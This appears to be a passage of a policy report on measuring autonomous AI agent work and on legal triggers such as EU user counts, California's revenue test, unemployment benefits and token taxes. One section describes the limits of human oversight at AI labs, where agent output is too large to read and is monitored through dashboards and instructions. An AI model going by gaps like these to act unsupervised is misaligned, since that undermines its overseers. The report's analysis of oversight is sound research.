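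The two OpenAI papers seem to disagree about how far companies have moved to agents. Chatterji and colleagues found that chat and other non-agentic tools generated the overwhelming majority of enterprise text up to March, while Johnston and colleagues found that Codex generated 63.3% of text on workplace plans by June. Companies may have moved to agents very quickly in the spring. But Johnston and colleagues also included the Business plan, which Chatterji and colleagues left out, and a small number of heavy users there could account for much of the difference. Someone who read only the Chatterji paper, published in August with data ending in March, would think that workplace AI was still nearly all chat.

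### Agents inside the AI companies

OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much. On June 11, the median employee had Codex working for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours of Codex work a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Those figures exclude agents started by scripts.

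*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents that Anthropic employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research division the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report.

The ratio depends heavily on how Anthropic counts hours. Wilmers and colleagues add up the hours of helper agents that run at the same time, and leave out waits only if they last more than 30 minutes, so some of the six hours may be idle time. They also assume that employees work 40 hours a week. If employees actually work 60, the ratio falls to 4 to 1.

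Even so, the total is large. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). At 40 hours each, they work about 140,000 hours a week. Six times as many agent hours would be 840,000 a week, or about 5,000 agents running day and night.

No customer pays for the autonomous work AI does inside the labs, so a signal based on customers' payments could stay flat while that work grew several times over.

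The 6-to-1 ratio also excludes fleets of agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report. Those agents are the most relevant to measuring autonomous work. The total did include them in March, when agents' hours first passed employees' hours, so the March and August figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic hasn't said how many hours its fully autonomous agents worked in August.

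Nobody could closely review everything the interactive agents write, either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the report's estimate that reading one week of agents' output would take 424 hours for engineering and research staff, at 250 words a minute. Someone who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. Much of the text may not need reading, and automated tests can check some of the code, but Anthropic clearly does not supervise its agents by reading every step.

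Employees do supervise agents in other ways, such as by writing instructions for them or building dashboards to monitor them. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond.

### Why weekends can stay quiet as delegation grows

That 80% helps reconcile the provider records with Ramp's finding that Sunday's share of token use fell. If agents stop and wait for a person, they do most of their work on days when people are there to answer, no matter how much they do after each answer.

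Suppose an engineer sends an agent 50 prompts each weekday and 10 on each day of the weekend, 270 in all. Sunday's share of the prompts is 10/270, or 3.7%. If each prompt sets off one action, Sunday's share of the work is also 3.7%. If each sets off 100 actions, the engineer has delegated far more, and Sunday's share is still 3.7%. In general, where *p* is the number of prompts on a day and *c* is the number of tokens each prompt uses,

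Sunday share = (p on Sunday × c) / (p over the whole week × c)

and *c* cancels out. Delegating more work per prompt changes Sunday's share only if runs last past midnight or if prompts on different days set off different amounts of work.

Few interactive runs last that long. Even at their peak in January, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Turns could have become many times longer since then without moving much work from Friday to Sunday.

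The Claude Code studies leave out agents that start without a prompt. Anthropic says this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity and that measuring it is a priority. Ramp's token counts should include it for customers who pay by the token. The falling Sunday share means that these customers' non-interactive agents either use a modest share of tokens or work mostly on weekdays, when requests and code changes come in.

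None of this explains why Sunday's share fell instead of holding steady. The most likely reason is a change in who uses agents. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a regular study of how people use Claude, found that on weekends people use Claude Code more for designing AI agents, trading and games, and less for tasks such as backend architecture and API debugging. Weekend use therefore leans toward side projects, which fits with hobbyists now accounting for a smaller share of use.

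Sunday's share of use would also fall as agents spread to office staff, who work mostly on weekdays. Codex use grew fastest outside software development. In the index, work-related conversations on nights and weekends skew toward tasks from higher-paid occupations, and clerical work and telemarketing make up a smaller share than during office hours.

The index offers some direct evidence that Claude usage follows the working week. The share of personal conversations in the chat and Cowork products rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. If people had the same number of personal conversations every day, work conversations fell by almost half on weekends, from 65 for every 35 personal ones to about 35. If personal use rose on weekends, the fall was smaller. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Code and on its API.

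These are shares of conversations, not tokens, so a few agents working all weekend could use an enormous number of tokens and barely change the shares. Anthropic now samples its data by the hour and could publish daily token counts separately for interactive and non-interactive sessions, which would show directly whether agents work on Sundays.

Ramp's data doesn't measure weekend AI use inside the AI companies. Customers' agents could run during office hours while the labs' own agents run experiments all weekend. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its internal use by day of the week.

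### How far to trust the companies' figures

These studies come mostly from employees of the companies they examine. Holtz and Tambe, the outside academics on the two OpenAI papers, were paid contractors, and OpenAI's finance chief was among the reviewers of the Codex paper. The companies don't clearly benefit from exaggerating in one direction, since evidence of autonomy helps sell agents and evidence of supervision reassures regulators. But they choose what to release. For example, Chatterji and colleagues used only a random sample of public companies in part of their analysis to avoid disclosing commercially sensitive information.

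Outsiders can't rerun the analysis either, because the conversations are private. Even Anthropic's researchers can't inspect the data behind the API scores, so they rely largely on Claude's labels. They can test the labels on internal data, but Anthropic's employees may use agents differently than its customers do.

A change in how a company labels its data can look like a change in behavior. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of businesses' API use followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use in its chat product. The automated share on the API had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic classifies workflows, so it may not mean that businesses took work back from AI. Anthropic's two autonomy scales are also hard to combine, because the February study rates single actions from 1 to 10 and the June index rates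 conversations from 1 to 5.

The June scores are still useful for comparing products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. The median blog post, for example, took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code.

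Each company's records also cover only its own products, so a firm that switches from Claude Code to Codex lowers Anthropic's count of agent use and raises OpenAI's. Adding up the figures would help, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as a turn, a session and human involvement.

The companies also choose when to publish. In mid-November, Anthropic's Economic Index web page still listed June 26 as its last update, although the company had been sampling its data continuously.

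Outsiders can check a provider's figures when customers share their logs. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, uses Claude Code records from companies that connect them to Jellyfish, which tracks the output of engineering teams. The median turn lasted about one minute, close to Anthropic's 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. Some of the difference is idle time. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

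In 83% of those longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. This difference is partly due to how a turn is defined. A turn ends when the user steps in, so only turns that people leave alone can become long. Jellyfish also didn't separate runs started by a person from runs started by a script, while Anthropic's turn lengths come only from interactive sessions. Scripted runs may therefore explain part of the gap between the two companies' longest turns.

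## Numerical triggers in law and how these signals would have behaved

AI companies' logs come closest to measuring autonomous work, but legislators have mostly used simpler numbers to trigger rules automatically, such as counts of business users, revenue and the unemployment rate. One of these rules dates from 1970, and its failures are a useful guide to how a trigger based on card spending or token counts might behave.

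### What a trigger needs

Suppose a legislature requires inspectors to visit any firm whose AI agents do more than 10,000 hours of autonomous work a month. The rule would measure what the legislature cares about, but it would be unworkable because the result depends on how many tokens count as an hour of human work. Pell Freight, the invented company whose agents process invoices overnight, would be far below the threshold at a million tokens per hour and well above it at 100,000. Both rates are defensible, so the company and the inspector could use the same logs in court to support opposite conclusions.

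The legislature could instead base the trigger on monthly AI bills, which a judge can check. But the inspectors would then visit Northgate Software, which has the bigger bill even though its engineers approve every step.

A trigger therefore needs a number that moves with the harm and that a court can check, and it is hard to find one that does both. Someone also has to publish the number while there is still time to act. Firms shouldn't be able to change it without changing what they do, as Pell could by paying a clerk to approve batches unread. The number's definition has to stay the same, or the law has to state what happens when it changes.

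### The EU's 10,000 business users

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". They must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model gets this status if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model after considering seven criteria in Annex XIII.

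One of the seven criteria is the model's reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reaching that threshold triggers nothing by itself, because it settles only this criterion and the Commission still has to make a decision.

Nobody routinely publishes how many business users a provider has. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching high-impact capabilities, but they have no duty to report their number of business users, so the Commission has to ask for it.

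The exact answer hardly matters for a popular model. According to Kharazian, 44.8% of customers on Ramp, a single payments platform, paid Anthropic in October 2026. That is about 38,000 US businesses, so Anthropic very probably has more than 10,000 business customers in the EU too.

The wording causes more trouble for smaller providers. A "registered" user need not be active, so a business that signed up in 2024 and never came back still counts. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large platforms, instead counts business users who were active during the year. A firm that downloads an open-weight model may not register with anyone, so a widely used open model could have a count near zero. If a cloud company adds a model to its catalog, a regulator could argue that the model is immediately available to all of that company's business customers, even if none of them has tried it.

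Annex XIII also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and the European Commission has said that these factors can be decisive. However, the EU set a number only for reach, which is easy to count, and left autonomy to officials' judgment. That is reasonable while nobody can measure autonomy well, but it means that a surge in unsupervised work would not automatically trigger any rule. Under the EU AI Act, thresholds should also be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A count of business users predicts how many firms a failure could affect, but not what the model can do.

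The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

### California's $500 million

California's SB 53 uses revenue to decide which AI developers have heavier duties. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a "frontier developer" must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

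A developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

Revenue is a suitable trigger here because the legislature wanted to identify developers with the money to comply, not those whose models do the most work. The leading companies clearly exceed the threshold. Anthropic, for example, earned nearly three times that amount in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

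The calendar-year test is slow to cover new developers. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and then grew twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic did, would earn $1.2 billion in 2027 but would not face the heavier duties until January 2028.

Each company works out its own revenue, and the act doesn't define "gross revenues" or require companies to file the figure with the state. A developer that sells $550 million of tokens through cloud companies that keep 20% could count either $550 million or $440 million as revenue, depending on its accounting, and only the first figure exceeds the threshold.

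A lab that is funded by investors and sells nothing would stay under the revenue threshold however many agents it ran, even though internal use is one of the risks that the heavier duties are meant to cover. The legislature recognized part of this problem in its findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that this may require more legislation.

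SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including the numerical thresholds. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue is a simple test, but outsiders can't easily verify a private company's revenue. Two press reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue, published nine days apart in the fall of 2026, differed by $20 billion.

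### Unemployment rates and extended benefits

US unemployment insurance typically pays for up to 26 weeks. When unemployment in a state is unusually high, the federal-state Extended Benefits program adds 13 or 20 weeks without a new vote in Congress. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, describe four ways for a state to qualify:

| Measure | Level | Comparison with earlier years | Where it applied in spring 2021 | Extra weeks |
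|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | All states | 13 |
| Insured unemployment rate | 6% | None | 37 states | 13 |
| Total unemployment rate | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | About half of states | 13 |
| Total unemployment rate | 8% | Same as above | About half of states | 20 |

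The insured rate is the share of covered workers claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. States compute it every week from their own claims records (Federal Register, 2014). The total rate is a three-month average of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey-based unemployment rate.

Governments produce both numbers on a fixed schedule, and nobody disputes their legal standing. The trigger still failed in the winter of 2020–21, when millions of people had been out of work for months. Since 1980 the insured rate has left out people who have moved from regular to extended benefits. In Minnesota so many people had moved that the official rate fell to 4.80%, just under the threshold, and extended benefits stopped in December 2020. The state had paid them to 25,302 people in the final week. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate was 7.41% with those people included. The same thing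 happened in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been collecting extended benefits.

An AI trigger could fail in the same way. The employment-weighted share of firms using AI falls when those firms lay people off, so a rule based on that share could switch off because AI was replacing workers.

The comparison with earlier years causes a different failure. A state with 9% unemployment for three years in a row doesn't meet the 110% test, because its rate hasn't risen. Congress lengthened the comparison to three years for most of the Great Recession. Rounding can also change the result. If a state's rate goes from 6.5% to 7.1%, the ratio is 1.092, which passes when rounded to one decimal place and fails when rounded to two. The Department of Labor had to settle the rounding by regulation in *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016).

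The insured rate also depends on how many unemployed people claim and receive benefits. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports that Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3% over 2025, while the number of people who applied and became eligible for benefits fell 12.8%. A state that makes benefits harder to claim therefore makes the trigger less likely to go off.

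In spring 2026 the program was off in every state, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* A Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, would rewrite the triggers and put into the federal statute one based on each state's total unemployment rate.

### Bills that would produce better data

Some members of Congress want to use unemployment as a trigger for AI policy too. In February, Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill under which the government would respond automatically if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The unemployment rate is timely and hard to manipulate, but it rises for many reasons, including the pandemic, which pushed it to 14.8% in April 2020.

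The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would ask employers whether AI caused their layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and Representative Steven Horsford introduced a House version on June 18, 2026. Under the House text, public companies and federal agencies would tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating their work. They would also report how many people they had hired or were retraining because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to refill.

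Employers would have 30 days after each quarter ends to report, and the department would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff on January 2 might not appear in the data until May 30, while one on March 31 would appear within two months. That is slower than the Census Bureau's business survey but quick for data on the causes of layoffs, which hardly exist now. To save effort, the department could add the questions to an existing survey, including one run by the Census Bureau.

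Supporters want the facts before choosing a policy. According to Sen. Warner's office (2025), Hawley argued that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years and that Americans need an accurate account of its effects.

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2026), a review of six bills including this one, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The House text doesn't define "substantially due" and sets no penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose an insurance agency loses its biggest client the same month it gives claims processing to AI agents, then lays off 15 people. It could honestly report 15 AI layoffs or none. A company might prefer to report 15 if it wants to impress investors, or none if it fears a boycott or a new tax.

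The question about unfilled positions may be the most useful. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically* that AI hasn't led to a pickup in layoffs, but that some companies may be delaying hiring while they introduce it. A count of layoffs alone would miss delayed hiring. But the House text covers only positions that someone held during the previous quarter, so a growing company that gives new work to agents instead of creating jobs would have nothing to report.

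Private companies would be exempt unless the Labor Department included them by regulation, so Pell Freight might never have to answer. The answers also would not show how much work AI does or who supervises it.

Another Warner bill comes closer to that. Sen. Warner's office's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) describes a process for companies to send the Labor Department aggregated data on how people use AI, by task and place and over time, including up to two years of past data. The data would probably be like the records behind the Anthropic and OpenAI studies, and sent on a regular schedule instead of published when a company chose. But taking part would be voluntary, so a company could stay out if its numbers looked bad. If the data included the share of agents' actions that no person approved, the government would have its first regular figure on autonomy.

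Two further bills would mostly improve statistics on AI and work. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Sen. Banks's office (2026). The AWARE Act, which a House committee has advanced, would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics compile figures on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. All of these bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

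### Taxing tokens

A tax on tokens would both act on a signal and produce data. The most developed proposal is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 6. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, large AI companies would pay 2% of the fair market value of the tokens their models process or 3% of what they receive for AI services, including from certain deals with affiliated companies, whichever is higher. The money would pay for public-interest jobs in areas such as child care and housing.

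Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5% on the U-4 measure, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. A recession unrelated to AI would therefore also raise the tax on AI, although the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

Casar told DealBook that the bill taxes the higher amount so that companies can't avoid the tax by changing the definition of a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. But taxing the value of tokens already prevents most of this avoidance, because if a company made its tokens twice as long and charged twice as much for each, their total value would stay the same.

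The higher-of-two rule matters more for companies that give tokens away or sell them below market price. The rates are 2% of the tokens' value and 3% of revenue, so the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what the company receives. If a million subscribers each pay $200 a month and use tokens worth $1,000, the revenue calculation gives $6 million a month and the token calculation gives $20 million. If "processed" also covers the tokens that an AI company's own agents use, the tax would reach work that doesn't appear in customer payments, though the bill excludes some research uses.

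Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor, proposed a flat tax of under 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. A flat tax becomes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper. Fifty cents was 43% of the effective price Ramp measured when prices peaked in March and 74% of the price in early September. By late October it was more than the 46 cents Ramp's customers were paying for OpenAI's models.

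Supporters argue that a token tax would grow with the problem it pays for, and that it is practical because AI companies already meter tokens to bill their largest customers, as Casar wrote in The American Prospect. The idea also has support beyond the left. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Bill Gates favors a token tax because the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a 3% tax on revenue from model use a reasonable solution.

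Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues in a statement that Rep. Casar's office published in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would raise little money if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. Current revenue suggests the tax could raise billions of dollars a year even with unemployment around 4%. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion. If the tax covered all of it, a 3% rate would raise about $3.9 billion a year, enough to pay for roughly 49,000 jobs at $80,000 each.

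Many economists prefer not to tax what businesses buy for production, because firms then choose worse production methods to avoid the tax. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), based on work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, therefore separates AI services sold to final users from AI that firms use as productive capital. (Korinek is an unpaid economic adviser to Anthropic.) Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* uses the same distinction to oppose a tax on computing. This objection would cover most of the agents that the tax is meant to reach, since businesses are the main users of agents.

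Michel (2026), in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, argues that taxing AI would hurt the workers it is meant to help. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* instead favors stronger taxes on capital income, where much of the gain from AI is likely to go. According to PYMNTS, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out that a company pays less tax overall when it replaces workers with machines, and suggests that fixing this could work better than a tax on computing. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026) reports that the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts officials could even identify a single token. That is a serious problem for Cuban's flat tax but a smaller one for Casar's.

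A token tax would require companies to count tokens in a standard way and report them under penalty of law. Federal law keeps individual tax returns confidential, so the public would see totals at best, and perhaps not even those if only a few companies paid the tax. Pell's tokens would also still look the same as Northgate's.

### Three invented triggers on real data

None of the signals in the earlier chapters has ever been a legal trigger, but the published data can be used to test how some of them would have behaved as triggers. The three thresholds used here are invented.

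The first rule applies once 15% of businesses report using AI in the Census Bureau's survey. It would have taken effect in November 2025, when the reported share jumped from about 10% to 17.3%, mostly because the bureau broadened its question. Under the old question, the share was rising about four points a year and would have reached 15% around January 2027.

The rule was arguably right by accident, since the new question probably comes closer to what a legislature would mean by "using AI". But a firm that challenged the rule in court would have a good case that the legislature chose 15% with the old question in mind. The firm could raise another objection after October 2026, when the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence".

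A threshold close to the actual rate can be crossed repeatedly. Under the new question, the rate would have risen above an 18% threshold in late January 2026, fallen below it two weeks later and risen above it again by early March. Averaging six readings would have prevented most of these reversals, but the average lags by about five weeks when the rate is rising steadily.

The second rule applies when the median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends more than $7,500 per employee in a month:

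| Month in 2026 | First published | Over the line? | Later figure | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | $7,401 | No | $7,976 | Yes |
| August | $7,205 | No | $8,568 | Yes |
| September | $9,568 | Yes | about $9,360 | Yes |
| October | $10,200 | Yes | – | – |

Ramp published the higher July figure and the first August figure in the same release. The rule would then have applied to July, which was already over, but not to August. It would have applied again from September, and Ramp later raised August above the threshold as well. A law would have to specify which version of a figure counts. First figures are available sooner, but if the later figures are right, the first ones gave the wrong result in two of these four months. Waiting for revisions would make the rule more accurate but delay its application by at least a month.

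A dollar threshold also represents more use as prices fall. At Ramp's effective price, $7,500 bought about 6.5 billion tokens in March and 11 billion in early September. According to Kharazian, the top 1% consists largely of venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, whose spending tends to move together. A bad year for venture capital could therefore stop the rule from applying, even if agents were doing more work in the rest of the economy.

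The third rule requires companies to keep detailed logs of their agents' actions while Sunday's share of business token use is above 8%. The share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so the requirement would have applied at first and then lapsed, just as agents came to account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter. That would have been a mistake if many of those agents worked without supervision on weekdays.

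The rule would also have been too late. Kharazian and Stevens published both figures in the same note on November 30, 2026, about eleven months after the line was crossed. By the time a regulator could have learned of the crossing, the figure had moved back across the line.

### Whether heavy users are the firms that cut jobs

Even a trigger with a timely and stable number could target the wrong firms. Many of the proposals for Congress start from the worry that companies will replace workers with AI, which suggests a rule for companies that use it heavily. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a study that linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' workforce data for more than 21,000 US firms. Employment at firms that adopted AI grew 10.2% over the following two years.

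All of that growth came from heavy adopters, which the study defined as the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, about $30 a month, in their first three months. Firms that spent less showed no statistically significant change. Entry-level employment at the heavy adopters grew 12%, and the increase appeared only after six to twelve months.

Kharazian attributes the 10% to "firms that adopt AI" in one place and to companies that "invest heavily" in another. If it applies only to the third of adopters that invested most heavily, and the rest didn't change, the average change across all adopters was about 3.4%.

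The study doesn't establish that AI caused the hiring. Adopters were already larger and growing faster, and more likely to have venture funding. A startup that has just raised $50 million will often hire engineers and buy coding agents in the same quarter, and its payroll would have grown without the agents. A control group helps only if it contains firms that were about to expand for the same reasons. The delay before hiring rose is some evidence for Kharazian's explanation that firms expand after learning to use AI well, but firms also take months to hire after raising money.

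The study's timing limits what it can show about agents. The study came out in June 2026, so any firm with two full years of data had adopted AI by mid-2024, when businesses mostly used it for chat and coding assistance under close supervision.

Heavy users of AI can also add staff while other firms lose jobs. Suppose one accounting firm in a town buys AI agents, cuts its prices and grows from 100 employees to 110, while three competitors without AI shrink from 100 each to 90. The town has lost 20 accounting jobs overall. A tax or reporting duty on heavy users would fall on the only firm that hired, and a quarterly report of AI layoffs would show none because the shrinking firms don't use AI.

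The Census Bureau's supplement, by contrast, found that firms using AI in more business functions were more likely to have cut jobs, although very few had. The two results can both be true, since Ramp's sample leans toward young, growing companies and the Census supplement covers all kinds. A law that used spending per employee as a sign of job loss would therefore rely on a link that is weak in the Census data and runs the opposite way in Ramp's.

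Job growth is irrelevant to a regulator worried about oversight, because a firm can double its staff and still let its agents run unsupervised all night. Heavy AI spending is a better indicator of unsupervised work than of job loss, because a firm that spends very little on AI can't have much autonomous work running on paid services. But a firm could be among the study's heavy adopters by spending $30 per employee a month, which would buy little more than a chat subscription for each employee.
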